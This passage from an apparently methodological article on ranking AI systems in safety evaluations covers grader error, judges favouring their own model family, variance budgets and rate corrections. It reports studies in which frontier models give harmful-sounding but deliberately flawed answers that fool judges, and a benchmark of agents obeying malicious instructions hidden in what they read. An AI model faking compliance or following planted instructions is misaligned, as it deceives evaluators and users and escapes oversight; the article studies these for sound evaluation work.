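The comparison includes defenses that work in different ways, so the grader may misjudge some more often than others. Some block a harmful exchange, while others alter the request and let the model write its own answer. Suppose one defense of each kind stops every attack. If the blocking defense always returns a standard refusal, the grader should almost never misread it. With the other defense, the model phrases each refusal differently, and a false positive rate of 0.1% would produce a measured attack success rate of about 8% after 80 attempts. The blocking defense would then rank higher even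 though both stopped every attack.

Measured differences between defenses can be small enough for grader error to explain. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested six defenses on six open models, using Llama Guard 3 as the grader and human checks on a subset of its verdicts. For the five defenses tested on single prompts, average attack success rates ranged from 10.7% to 16.0%, compared with 13.3% with no defense. At these rates, a false positive rate 6 percentage points higher on one defense's responses than on another's would be enough to produce a gap as large as the whole range.

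One of the five defenses shows how much the results vary even when a defense has no effect. This filter, which blocks prompts with statistically unusual text, detected no attacks in 3,000 records, so it could not have affected the models' answers. Yet the average attack success rate was 1.8 points lower with the filter than without it. For one model, Phi-4, the rate fell from 24% to 11%. For another, Gemma, it rose from 0% to 5%, which Pratap and colleagues count among the cases where a defense made a model less safe. These changes must come from differences between the runs, whether in the responses, the verdicts or the set-up.

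The data therefore give little support for any order among the five defenses. Pratap and colleagues note that the ranking of defenses changed from model to model, while the ranking of models was almost the same under every defense. Granite and Phi-4 were the two most vulnerable models in every single-prompt test, usually by a wide margin. A second grader could check the order of the defenses using only the stored responses, but the team withheld the harmful ones to prevent misuse, so outsiders cannot regrade them.

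## Comparing models

In several of the attack studies, the ranking of models was more stable than the ranking of attacks. Model rankings can still reverse, for example when graders use different definitions, are biased towards models from their own family, or label useless answers as harmful.

### A ranking that changed with the classifier

*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) studied whether a model's written reasoning acknowledges what influenced its answer, a property called faithfulness. Twelve open-weight models answered 498 multiple-choice questions with and without hints that pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases a model switched to the hinted answer, and three classifiers decided whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint.

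The simplest classifier searched for 38 word patterns, such as "the professor suggested". The second, a pipeline, ran the same search and sent every case without a match to a panel of three language models. The third, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the hint served as a reason for the answer or only came up in passing. The three classifiers found acknowledgement in 74.4%, 82.6% and 69.7% of cases, respectively.

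Qwen3.5-27B ranked first with the pipeline, at 98.9%, and seventh with Sonnet, at 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B ranked ninth with the pipeline and third with Sonnet. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.67, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.90. They ordered 15 of the 66 model pairs differently, and 11 of those pairs include Qwen3.5-27B or OLMo-3.1-32B. Seed-1.6-Flash came last in both rankings. The top and bottom were the most stable parts of Zhang's ranking, but here the top place changed.

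Young does not split the variance, so the split below is a new calculation from the published rates of the 12 models under the pipeline and Sonnet. It leaves out the word search, which shares many errors with the pipeline because it is the pipeline's first stage. The word search's published rates also conflict, since the rates by hint type imply an overall rate of about 82%, not the published 74.4%.

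| Source | Variance |
|---|---|
| Models | 208 |
| Classifiers | 70 |
| Model-by-classifier interaction and random error | 62 |

With one classifier, the generalizability coefficient is 0.77 and the minimum detectable difference is about 22 points. Only 18 of the 66 model pairs are that far apart in Sonnet's ranking. These figures are rough because two classifiers are a very small sample. Even if we assume the two are typical, the usual interval for the interaction variance gives a minimum detectable difference from 15 to 37 points. Classifiers can also disagree about the order of two models when one of them shows a gap above 22 points. The pipeline put Qwen3.5-27B 27 points ahead of OLMo-3.1-32B, while Sonnet put it 13 points behind.

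### Mention and dependence

The classifiers disagreed far more about some hints than others:

| Type of hint | Pipeline | Sonnet | Kappa | Only the pipeline found acknowledgement | Only Sonnet did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, such as a professor's suggestion | 97.3% | 53.9% | 0.06 | 883 | 2 |
| Consistency with an earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% | 0.11 | 267 | 52 |
| Metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% | 0.36 | 151 | 297 |
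| Unethical | 88.4% | 79.4% | 0.35 | 432 | 141 |
| Grader | 80.6% | 77.7% | 0.42 | 313 | 230 |

For sycophancy, Sonnet was simply stricter than the pipeline, since it accepted almost nothing that the pipeline had rejected. Uniform strictness would preserve the order of the models, but the mix of hints differed between models because each contributed only the cases in which it had changed its answer, from 554 for one model to 1,308 for another. The classifiers all graded the same cases. A model that changed its answer mostly after sycophantic hints would lose more under Sonnet than one that did so mostly after grader hints, even if both wrote the same kind of reasoning.

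The mix of hint types cannot fully explain why Sonnet's rate for OLMo-3.1-32B was 9.1 points above the pipeline's. Metadata is the only type of hint for which Sonnet gave the higher rate, and at most 498 of OLMo's 997 cases can be metadata cases, one per question. Even with all 498, the average differences in the table would put Sonnet only about 3 points above the pipeline. The rest of the gap must come from how OLMo writes or from errors specific to it. Ranking the models separately for each type of hint would remove the effect of the mix.

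Young argues that the classifiers measure different things. In a typical disputed case, the reasoning mentions that a professor suggested answer B, then works through the chemistry and also reaches B. The word search counts this as acknowledgement because the reasoning mentions the hint, but Sonnet does not because the reasoning presents the answer as the result of independent analysis.

Young considers both readings defensible, but the stricter one seems closer to faithfulness. The model gave a different answer without the hint, so its claim to have reached B independently is probably false. A mention of the hint may be enough for someone who only wants to be warned that the prompt contained one.

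Averaging reduces error when graders are imperfect measures of the same quantity. Here they measure different quantities, so the average would describe neither how often models mention hints nor how often they acknowledge relying on them. The order would also depend on an arbitrary weight, since Qwen3.5-27B ranks above OLMo-3.1-32B only if the pipeline counts for more than about a third of the average. Adding more word searches to the panel would make Qwen's lead look more secure without settling which definition is right.

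Some of the disagreement may be ordinary error, but the study has no human labels to check the judgments against. The pipeline's panel saw only 4,000 characters of each model's reasoning, so it could have missed acknowledgements in longer texts. Sonnet counted a remark about the "expected format" as a reference to a metadata hint, which could be a false positive. Averaging over several judges that use the same definition could reduce errors like these.

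### A ranking that held

*Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) measured a form of sycophancy in 18 models, specifically how far a model's support for a claim follows what the user seems to believe. Two language models wrote the prompts, about 32 for each of 349 claims, to sound sceptical, neutral or convinced. Two judges, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, estimated the claim's probability as expressed in each prompt and each response. The instructions defined this probability as the fair price of a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true.

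For each model and claim, the team then fitted

log-odds of the model's expressed belief = baseline + slope × log-odds of the user's apparent belief

The Pander Score is the average slope times 100. A score of 20 means the model's expressed belief moves about a fifth as far as the user's. In conversation, the current flagship models scored from 1 for Claude Fable 5 to 28 for GLM-5.2. Of the 153 pairs among all 18 models, 138 differed significantly.

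Using either judge alone changed the order only among statistically tied models. The team also used a third judge, Claude Sonnet 5, on a sample of 70 claims and eight models. Replacing the original pair with Sonnet 5 reversed no significant ordering. In conversation, every significant difference stayed significant. When users gave the model a task instead of asking a question, up to five of 20 significant differences lost significance.

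The prompts made slightly more difference. Scoring GPT-5.4-mini's prompts and Gemini's prompts separately reversed none of the significant orderings in conversation and one of 124 in tasks. The scores themselves were much less stable than the orderings. In conversation, every model scored 8 to 22 points higher on GPT-5.4-mini's prompts than on Gemini's. In tasks, every model scored 6 to 34 points higher when GPT-5.4-mini was the only judge than when Gemini was.

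The design helps explain why the order held. If a judge adds the same amount to the log-odds of every response from one model, the baseline absorbs it and the slope does not change. This kind of constant bias would distort an ordinary rate, but it does not affect the score. If a judge exaggerates the log-odds of all responses by the same factor, every slope grows by that factor and the order stays the same. The remaining risk is that a judge exaggerates one model's changes more than another's, which could change the order.

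The published scores also exclude responses on which the two judges differed by more than 0.2, so each model's score is based on a slightly different set of prompts. To check the effect of this, Botas and colleagues rescored eight flagship models on the prompts retained for all eight, and only three tied models changed places.

Whether a ranking survives a change of grader depends on how far apart the models are compared with how unevenly the change moves their scores. Substituting Claude Sonnet 5, with the same instructions as the original judges, moved conversational Pander Scores by an average of 2 to 3 points. The models in Young's study were no closer together, with rates spanning 62 points under the pipeline and 50 under Sonnet, but switching from the pipeline to Sonnet lowered one model's rate by 31 points and raised another's by 9. Unlike the Pander judges, Young's classifiers measured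 different things from one another.

Whether graders are related to the models they grade does not explain the contrast between the two studies. None of the language-model graders in Young's study belonged to the same family as a model under test, and the ranking still failed. Both of the main Pander Score judges were among the 18 models under test. Using unrelated graders removes only one source of uneven error.

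Even a fixed panel of judges can rank models differently if the definition of failure changes. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 500 prompts about risks to children. Three judges scored each response from 1 to 5, and a combined score of about 1.7 or more counted as a failure. GPT-5.4 failed most often, at 58%, compared with 34% for Kimi K2 Thinking and 33% for Grok 4.1. But Grok had about 127 responses with a score of 4 or more, compared with 70 for Kimi and 52 for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 is therefore the worst of the three if any unsafe help counts as a failure, but the best if only severe failures count.

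### Graders that favour their own family

A judge that scores its own model family well may be biased, or the family may be good. To distinguish these, researchers have several judges score the same responses and check whether a judge is more lenient on its own family than on other models. In the Microsoft study, for example, the Opus-4.7 judge scored its own model's compliance 33 points higher than the GPT-5.5 judge did. It was also 17 points more lenient on Grok-4.3, so about half of the difference could be general leniency.

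In safety verdicts, the measured bias of judges towards their own model family has mostly been small. *INFUSE* (2026) tested whether AI agents obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. Three judges scored the same 2,996 records from 21 models. For agents from the GPT family, the compromise rate based on GPT-4o-mini's verdicts was 1.0 point below the average of the other two judges. For all other agents, it was 1.5 points above that average. GPT-4o-mini was therefore about 2.4 points more lenient towards its own family (calculated before rounding). The judges' rankings of the models had Spearman correlations of 0.92 to 0.95.

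*AURA-Eval* (2026) regraded 250 samples from each of four models that shared a developer with one of its three judges, after replacing that judge with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The share of safe verdicts moved by at most 2.0 points, and all four confidence intervals for the change included zero. This is reassuring about the panel but is weaker evidence about the individual judges, since the other two stayed in place and could outweigh a biased one.

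Shifts of this size can change the order only of models with similar failure rates. In Krishna-Kumar and colleagues' results, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 31.9% of the prompts, Grok 33.1% and Kimi 33.6%. The three judges included Gemini but no Grok or Kimi model. If the panel were 2 points too lenient on Gemini, that would be enough to explain its lead. The same shift could not change Gemini's rank relative to Claude Fable 5, which failed 2.3%.

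The rate at which two judges agree cannot show whether one favours its own model family, because it does not show which judge was harsher. *MHSafeEval* (2026) compared GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on AI counsellors with those of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on the reasoning that self-preference would raise agreement on OpenAI's counsellors. Agreement was 60% on GPT-3.5 and 62% on Gemini 2.5, which the study treats as evidence against bias. But a judge that was lenient towards its own family would disagree with the other judge more often, so self-preference could just as well lower agreement. Testing for it requires comparing each judge's harm rate for each counsellor.

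A judge can also be very uneven without favouring its own family. Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Talked Out of the Truth*, measured how often models that reason about images give way to a user's wrong claim. Judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google scored the same responses. Allowing for overall strictness, the GPT judge was 4.3 points lenient on its own model, the Claude judge 7.7 points harsh and the Gemini judge neutral. Islam and colleagues conclude that there was no systematic self-preference and attribute most of the disagreement to the Gemini judge's strictness. The rates for two of the models do not fit that description:

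| Verdicts | GPT-5.4-Mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT and Claude judges, average | 42.5% | 46.0% |
| Gemini judge | 70.1% | 31.1% |
| Final labels | 44.0% | 43.5% |

A strict judge would raise both rates, but the Gemini judge raised one by 28 points and lowered the other by 15, which is a large grader-by-system interaction. Islam and colleagues used this judge only to break ties and argue that it could not swing the results on its own. Yet GPT-5.4-Mini is 3.5 points behind Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the two main judges are averaged, and marginally ahead in the final labels. The final gap is too small to support any order, but breaking ties with this judge was enough to erase the 3.5-point gap.

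Self-preference appears more consistently in studies of general answer quality. *Play Favorites* (2025) controlled for answer quality and found that GPT judges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still scored their own answers too highly. Two older Claude models showed almost no such bias, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low. An evaluator therefore cannot correct for self-preference by subtracting the same amount from every score a judge gives itself.

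Judges favor their own answers even when the models' names are hidden. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared how judges ranked their own medical answers with how outside judges ranked the same answers. Every judge placed its own answer higher than the outsiders did, even Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments. Hiding the names removed only about 8% of the bias, presumably because judges prefer the style or content of answers like their own. Judges from model families that are not being tested are a better safeguard, although they may still share other preferences.

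### Answers that only sound harmful

In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2026) found that some frontier models respond to dangerous requests with answers that look compliant but do not work, such as a recipe with a deliberate error. All the judges they tested that rely on the response text mistook these fake answers for real ones.

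This can reverse a ranking if one model fakes answers and another refuses. Suppose a judge counts every harmful-sounding answer as a success:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 90% | 50% |
| Gives a harmful-sounding but useless answer | 0% | 45% |
| Gives real help | 10% | 5% |
| Measured attack success rate | 10% | 50% |

The judge gives model B a harm rate of 50%, five times model A's, even though B gives real help half as often. This happens because the judge's false positive rate is zero on A and 47% on B. If the evaluation is instead meant to measure whether a model appears willing to help, B's 50% is correct, so the evaluator has to decide whether to measure real help or apparent willingness.

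In *Strategic Dishonesty*, researchers gave more than 80 models harmful requests and an explicit choice to refuse, comply or pretend to comply, with an example of each in the prompt. Many frontier models chose to pretend, but the choice varied widely within model families. Grok-3 almost never pretended, while Grok-3-mini and Grok-4 often did. Evaluators therefore cannot assume that a judge has the same false positive rate on two models from one developer. Because the prompt offered dishonesty as an option, the experiment does not show how often these models fake answers in an ordinary evaluation.

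In a second experiment, the researchers told models to write answers that seemed harmful but contained deliberate flaws, then ran eight common judges on them. The apparent success rate rose with the models' general ability. Of the judges, Llama Guard seemed to do best, but only because it missed a lot of harmful content in general. More capable models were not significantly more willing to deceive (r = 0.21, p = 0.18, 41 models), but their fake answers were more convincing. When two models fake equally often, the more capable one may therefore look more harmful.

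Labels from people without specialist knowledge will not reliably correct this error. *Confusion is the Final Barrier*, by Yan, Sun and colleagues, raises a related concern that a jailbroken model may only be imitating dangerous language, which misleads the judge. A ranking by real harm should treat useless answers the same whether they result from deceit or ignorance.

Evaluators can check usefulness by asking questions with known answers. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) describes EvilMath, a set of ordinary maths problems reworded to involve dangerous or unethical subjects. A second rewording uses harmless but unusual subjects, such as magical potions, to show how much rewording alone affects accuracy. If a model solves the harmless versions but gets the harmful-sounding ones wrong, its apparent compliance overstates the help it gives. Evaluators could compare this drop in accuracy across models,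 though a model might treat maths problems differently from requests about weapons.

Panfilov and colleagues also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that measure a model's internal activity instead of its text. On three models with 32 billion parameters, the probes flagged over 99% of the fake answers and between 0.5% and 4.8% of ordinary ones. Probes require access to the model's internals, so outside evaluators cannot use them on most commercial models. They are also meant to detect dishonesty, so they probably would not catch an answer that is useless because the model made an honest mistake.

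## Choose the number of graders, requests and repeats

A researcher planning a comparison can pay for more requests, more graders or repeated verdicts. Variances from a pilot or a similar study show which of these would help most. The residual in the earlier formula has two parts, and separating them gives

relative error variance = (system × request variance) / requests + (system × grader variance) / graders + (system × request × grader variance) / (requests × graders) + repeat variance / (requests × graders × repeats)

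The third term comes from graders' stable reactions to particular responses, and the last comes from verdicts that change when a grader sees the same response again. If each system responds to each request only once, the system × request variance includes chance variation in the responses. Grading the same responses again does not reduce that variation.

### The limit with one grader

With a single grader, more requests shrink every term except the system × grader variance. The generalizability coefficient therefore cannot rise above

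system variance / (system variance + system × grader variance)

Suppose attack success rates have a standard deviation of 10 points between systems, and the grader-by-system interaction has one of 5 points. The limit is 100 / (100 + 25) = 0.80. The minimum detectable difference can't fall below 1.96 × √(2 × 25), or about 14 points, even with a million requests.

A fixed set of requests limits how much extra graders can help in the same way. Even with unlimited graders, the coefficient cannot exceed system variance / (system variance + system × request variance / requests).

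### Measurements on quality benchmarks

Anand estimated these variances from about 350,000 judgments. On three public benchmarks of answer quality, Anand tested 42 systems (14 models, each with three prompt configurations). Nine language-model judges scored every response three times on a scale from 0 to 5. A fourth set contained questions Anand chose because systems scored very differently on them in a pilot.

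Three of the nine judges were there to test how much the panel matters: a deliberately weak model, an old one, and a copy of another judge reached through a different provider. Anand treats the six current models as the main panel. The table gives the single-judge limit for both panels, and the number of judges needed for a coefficient of 0.8 with 30 questions and three verdicts per judge:

| Questions | Limit, nine judges | Judges needed | Limit, six current judges | Judges needed |
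|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.60 | 25 | 0.80 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.71 | 7 | 0.83 | 3 |
| Chosen in the pilot | 0.75 | 2 | 0.93 | 1 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.79 | 2 | 0.92 | 1 |

With the six current judges, one judge is enough on two of the four sets. The MT-Bench limit for a single judge is just under 0.8 before rounding, so adding questions could not bring one judge up to that target. Anand writes that the order of the sets is the same for both panels, but Arena-Hard and the pilot set swap places.

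Anand advises adding judges before adding items. The figure of 25 judges for MT-Bench makes this advice look stronger than it is, because it assumes 30 questions, which are barely enough for the target. Even unlimited judges would only reach 0.82 with that many questions. Based on the published variances, using all 80 MT-Bench questions would cut the requirement from 25 judges to about five, and the total number of verdicts by almost half.

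The limit also depends on whether "system" means a model or a prompt configuration. Differences between prompt configurations of the same model made up 56% of the system variance on MT-Bench. When Anand treated the model as the object of measurement, the nine-judge limit fell from 0.60 to 0.40. Variances from a study that ranked configurations therefore don't apply to one that ranks models.

Anand collected 17 improvements that papers had reported on MT-Bench to see whether they exceeded this kind of error. The median improvement was 0.17 points on the 0-to-5 scale, and all 17 were smaller than 0.54, the minimum detectable difference with one judge and 80 questions. However, that threshold is an average over very different pairs of systems. A new method and its baseline often share a model, so a judge probably reacts to them similarly, and the right threshold for such a pair may be lower.

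### Changing the question put to the judge

The grading protocol can matter as much as the number of judges. Anand also graded MT-Bench answers with the benchmark's own protocol, which uses a different prompt, a scale from 1 to 10, and reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding. On the systems, questions and judges common to both protocols, the single-judge limit rose from 0.62 to 0.80, and the number of judges needed with 30 questions fell from 18 to 3.

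Most of the improvement came from larger differences between systems. The published coefficients imply that, on a common scale, system variance roughly doubled while relative error variance fell by only about 16%. All three features changed together, so the experiment does not show which helped.

In another experiment, four judges compared 12 systems with a fixed baseline model on 24 questions and chose the better answer. This pairwise design raised the single-judge limit to 0.986, with an interval from 0.934 to 1.000. Without the oldest models, the limit was still at least 0.95. The judges agreed much more closely on which answer was better than on what score an answer deserved.

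Pairwise grading adds a bias from the order in which the answers are shown. A system's win rate was 8.6 points higher when the judge saw its answer before the baseline's. The advantage varied between systems, reaching 25 points for one, so using the same order throughout would not cancel it. The judge has to grade each pair in both orders, which doubles the number of calls.

Small differences can be undetectable even when the limit is near 1. The systems' win rates ranged from 10% to 87%, and a range that wide inflates any coefficient. With one judge, both orders and 500 questions, the minimum detectable difference was 10.1 points. Increasing the number of questions to 805 would lower it only to 9.8, but adding a second judge at 500 questions would lower it to 7.5.

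Pairwise grading suits a rank-order claim because it produces an order without estimating a rate. In a safety evaluation, though, many pairs would consist of two refusals, and forcing the grader to choose between them would provide no information about harm.

### Estimates from safety evaluations

All these figures concern answer quality. No published safety evaluation seems to have estimated the full set of variances with systems as the object of measurement. Messing priced 360 possible designs for AILuminate, but the goal was to measure an average safe rate rather than to rank systems.

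In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) tested their tool, SimpleAudit, in which one model plays the user, a second, the model under test, responds, and a third judges the conversation. They varied all three models on eight scenarios about safety and law in Norway. The model under test had the largest effect on the score, with a partial eta squared of 0.52, compared with 0.28 for the model playing the user and 0.25 for the judge. Partial eta squared compares the variation due to one factor with the variation the analysis leaves unexplained, so the three values are not shares of a total.

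The analysis has no interaction terms, so it cannot show how much a new judge would change the order of the models. Gautam and colleagues argue that most of the judge's effect is to shift every model's scores by the same amount, which cancels when models are compared, but they did not measure how much of the effect cancels. The model playing the user does affect comparisons. When they used their strongest model in that role, the differences between the safe models nearly disappeared.

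They also conclude that ten runs are enough for stable scores. For safe models, the average of nine runs typically differed from the ten-run average by 0.9 points, while a single run differed by 8.3. But the ten-run average includes those nine runs, and that overlap alone would produce a difference of about 0.9 points. The 8.3-point difference implies a standard deviation of about 11 points between runs. A ten-run average would then have a standard error of about 3.5 points, and the difference between two such averages would have a standard error of about 5 points.

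The data in *CyclicJudge* allow a rough estimate of the missing interaction. Five models both answered and judged MindEval, a benchmark of simulated mental health sessions whose 1-to-5 score covers empathy, safety and clinical appropriateness. The paper's averages for each model and judge give a model variance of 0.50, a judge variance of 0.13 and a remaining variance of 0.18. With one judge and the benchmark's 50 scenarios, the generalizability coefficient is 0.74.

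More scenarios would hardly change it, because the published confidence intervals imply that sampling scenarios contributes only about 0.002 of the 0.18. Nearly all of the remainder is therefore model × judge interaction. Yet four of the five judges put the models in the same order. Much of the interaction arises because some judges spread their scores more widely than others. The models' averages span 3.1 points with Claude as the judge and 0.8 with Qwen. As with the 12 wordings of a HarmBench grading prompt, a researcher should check for such differences in spread before paying for more judges.

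### A sample of graders or a fixed panel

The formulas so far treat the graders as a sample from a universe of graders, the set over which the conclusion should hold. If the researcher treats the graders as fixed instead, the system × grader variance, divided by the number of graders, counts as signal rather than error, as Kishore explains. For MT-Bench with one judge and 30 questions, this raises the coefficient from 0.46 to 0.77. With more questions, the coefficient would approach 1, because the limit from using a single grader no longer applies.

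The higher figure supports only a claim about this judge. That may be enough for a company checking which model triggers its own content filter less often, because it wants to predict that filter's verdicts. But a claim that one model is more harmful than another should still hold if the judge is replaced by an equally good grader, so the interaction has to count as error.

A researcher who treats graders as a sample also has to define the population they come from. Leaving out Anand's three unusual judges cut the system × judge variance on MT-Bench by about 60% relative to the system variance. The resulting limit, 0.80, is outside the 95% interval for the nine-judge limit (0.46 to 0.72). Such intervals reflect sampling error for a given kind of panel but don't account for uncertainty about which judges belong in it.

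### Related judges and small panels

Dividing the interaction by the number of graders assumes that their reactions to each system are independent. Anand tested this with five open-weight judges and found that, after adjusting for their use of the scale, they disagreed 2.17 times as much across model families as within them. If the figure is a ratio of variances, a family shares about 54% of its judges' interaction variance. The part of the error due to the interaction is then

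system × grader variance × (0.54 / families + 0.46 / judges)

Six judges from one family would be worth only about 1.6 independent judges, and adding more from that family would never bring the total to two. Six judges from three families would be worth nearly four. These figures are rough because the 54% comes from only five judges, but they show how a panel's size can overstate the number of independent judgments it provides. Running one model through two providers adds even less, since the resulting disagreement was at most 5% of the disagreement between different current models.

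Anand also found that mixing families did not reduce the number of judges required. A shared bias makes a panel look more reliable, so a mixed panel can have a lower coefficient and still better predict what other judges would conclude.

Variances estimated from only three graders are very uncertain. If the effects follow a normal distribution, a 95% interval for the variance in general strictness runs from about a quarter of the estimate to 40 times it. The interaction variance is less uncertain because every system provides information about it. With three graders and six systems, its interval runs from about half the estimate to three times it, so the lowest achievable minimum detectable difference could be 30% smaller or 75% larger than estimated. Planning with the upper end of the interval is safer. If the three graders are related, the interval is too narrow.

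### Rotating judges over responses

Having every judge grade every response is expensive. *CyclicJudge* proposes grading each response once and rotating the judges so that each grades an equal share of every system's responses. With five judges, the first grades responses 1, 6 and 11, the second grades 2, 7 and 12, and so on.

In this method, a judge's bias on a system is the judge's average score for that system minus the panel's average, so the biases on each system sum to zero over the panel. Because every judge has the same weight, the rotation cancels both a judge's general strictness and any extra harshness towards one system. The comparison then matches the full panel's, apart from random error.

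*CyclicJudge* tests four ways of spending five verdicts per question on MT-Bench, using repeated subsamples of a full set of scores for five models. The reference is the ranking from all the judges and responses:

| Allocation of five verdicts | Kendall's tau with the reference | Different model in first place |
|---|---|---|
| One judge grades everything | 0.66 | 51% |
| A random judge for each of five responses | 0.92 | 33% |
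| All five judges grade one response | 0.94 | 27% |
| Judges rotate over five responses | 0.96 | 20% |

Most of the gain comes from using several judges instead of one, and rotation adds a smaller improvement. On MindEval, using a single judge produced a different top model from the full panel's in 20% of subsamples, as expected when one of the five judges ranks a different model first. All three multi-judge methods produced the panel's top model in every subsample.

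Rotating the judges makes sense only if the panel's average is the right target. If all the judges favour polite answers, rotating them does not reduce that bias. The requests also have to be in random order, because one judge could get all the chemistry requests if they were sorted by topic. It helps to have the same judge grade every system's answer to a given request, as it does whenever graders divide the work.

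The budget counts only verdicts, so generating five responses uses no more of it than generating one. This is reasonable for short answers but not for AI agents that take hours to finish a task. For those agents, it may be more efficient to have all five judges grade one response. A fully crossed pilot is also better for estimating the interaction, because in a rotation the judges grade different responses.

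### Human raters or more items

People disagree about harm too, so studies with human raters face a similar choice. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, simulated ratings based on five datasets, including the DICES safety conversations and a collection of social media comments labelled for toxicity. They compared two simulated models, one of them deliberately noisier, by how well each matched human labels. They then looked for the smallest number of ratings that could reliably distinguish the two:

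| Dataset | Matching the majority label | Matching the full spread of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| DICES | 1,000 ratings, 1 per item | 500 ratings, 80 per item |
| Toxicity | 2,500 ratings, 1 per item | 1,000 ratings, 120 per item |

The best split between raters and items depends on the measure. Korn and Welty (2026) summarise the work in *Building better AI benchmarks* by saying that reliable results often need more than ten raters per item, but in the majority-label results, one rater per item works best. The 80-rater design for DICES would cover only about six conversations, far too few to represent the ways a chatbot can cause harm.

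These simulations measure how well a model reproduces human labels, so they apply most directly to choosing between automated graders. To rank systems by their rate of harmful responses, the researcher averages all the ratings. If different people rate each response, a fixed number of ratings gives the most precise average when every rating is of a new response. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) supports this, reporting that system rankings were consistently more stable when raters scored each document once than when they scored half as many documents twice.

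However, real raters label many items and bring the same habits to each. Pandita, Welty and colleagues repeated the analysis while tracking who gave each rating, in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026). On the toxicity data, where the same people had rated batches of 20 comments, the number of ratings needed for majority-label accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. On DICES, the p-value for the same measure at 5,000 ratings rose from 0.019 to 0.045. One rating per response is therefore a good plan only if many people share the work. If one person labels everything, the single-grader limit applies.

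Using human judges instead of language models does not remove the limit either. In data on the quality of summaries, Anand found that the system × rater variance was 7% to 13% of the system variance for language-model judges, 34% for experts and 67% for crowd workers. The corresponding limits are about 0.88 to 0.93 for language models, 0.75 for experts and 0.60 for crowd workers. Consistent judges are also not necessarily right. Going from one judge and 10 articles to nine judges and 50 articles raised the coefficient from 0.71 to 0.96, but Kendall's tau with the experts' ranking rose only from 0.60 to 0.71.

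### A worked budget

Suppose that a researcher has one grader and 30 requests and can afford twice as many verdicts. Anand's nine-judge results for MT-Bench give a system variance of 0.044, a system × request variance of 0.286 and a three-way variance of 0.267. The published limit implies a system × grader variance of about 0.029, and the coefficient at 30 questions implies a repeat variance of about 0.10. The options are:

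| Plan | Requests | Graders | Verdicts per grader and response | Generalizability coefficient | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30 | 1 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Repeat every verdict | 30 | 1 | 2 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Double the requests | 60 | 1 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Add a second grader | 30 | 2 | 1 | 0.59 | 0.48 |

Repeating the verdicts barely helps because it shrinks only the last term. A few repeats in a pilot are still useful for estimating that term.

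Doubling the requests halves every term except the system × grader one, and adding a second grader halves every term except the system × request one. The researcher should therefore compare those two terms and choose the option that halves the larger. Here the system × request term is 0.286/30 = 0.010 and the system × grader term is 0.029, so adding a second grader is the better choice. With fewer than about ten requests, doubling them would be better.

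The same reasoning gives the best split of a larger budget. For a fixed number of verdicts, the error is smallest when

requests / graders = (system × request variance) / (system × grader variance)

For MT-Bench, the ratio of requests to graders is about 10. Anand's search over possible designs gives similar results, with 30 requests and 4 graders when each system gets 120 verdicts, and 108 requests and 10 graders when each gets 1,080. The rule doesn't account for the cost of producing responses. Each new request needs a response from every system, while a new grader can read the existing responses, so when responses are expensive, the best design has more graders and fewer requests than the rule suggests.

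The HarmBench data with 12 wordings of a grading prompt allow a similar calculation for safety, with a second wording in place of a second grader. With 400 requests, the request term (at most about 2.5) is much smaller than the wording term (13.3), so adding a wording helps more than adding requests. Averaging over two wordings would lower the minimum detectable difference from about 11.0 to 8.4 points, while doubling the requests would lower it only to 10.6. With only 50 requests, the request term would be about 20, so doubling the requests would help more. It would lower the minimum detectable difference from about 16.0 to 13.4 points, while a second wording would lower it to 14.3.

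## Correct the rates and report only the comparisons that hold

When a grader is harsher on one system than another, the researcher can use human labels of both systems' outputs to correct the rates before ranking the systems.

### Correct each system separately

Epidemiologists face the same problem with screening tests that miss some cases and raise false alarms. Rogan and Gladen published the standard correction in 1978, in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*. It rearranges the formula for the expected attack success rate:

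true rate = (observed rate − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

In the earlier example, extra false alarms on system B made it look worse than A. The correction restores the true order:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Observed rate | 7.3% | 8.5% |
| False positive rate | 2% | 6% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 90% |
| Calculation | 5.3 / 88 | 2.5 / 84 |
| Corrected rate | 6% | 3% |

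Each system needs its own error rates. If the researcher used an average false positive rate of 4% for both, the corrected rates would be 3.8% for A and 5.2% for B, still in the wrong order. Correcting both systems with the same error rates subtracts the same amount from each and divides by the same number, which can widen the gap but can't reverse the order.

In the biology comparison, both judges wrongly put Gemma 3 about 12 points behind Qwen 2.5. When Fiedler corrected both models with shared error rates, the deficits grew to 33.0 and 21.8 points. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the 95% intervals were about 100 points wide or more. They were this wide because both judges' accuracy on Gemma's answers was close to chance, so the correction divided by a number near zero.

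### The cost in labels

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the Rogan–Gladen correction to language-model judges and give intervals that include uncertainty about the error rates. The variance of a corrected rate is approximately

[observed rate × (1 − observed rate) / responses + (1 − true rate)² × FPR × (1 − FPR) / harmless labels + true rate² × TPR × (1 − TPR) / harmful labels] / (TPR − FPR)²

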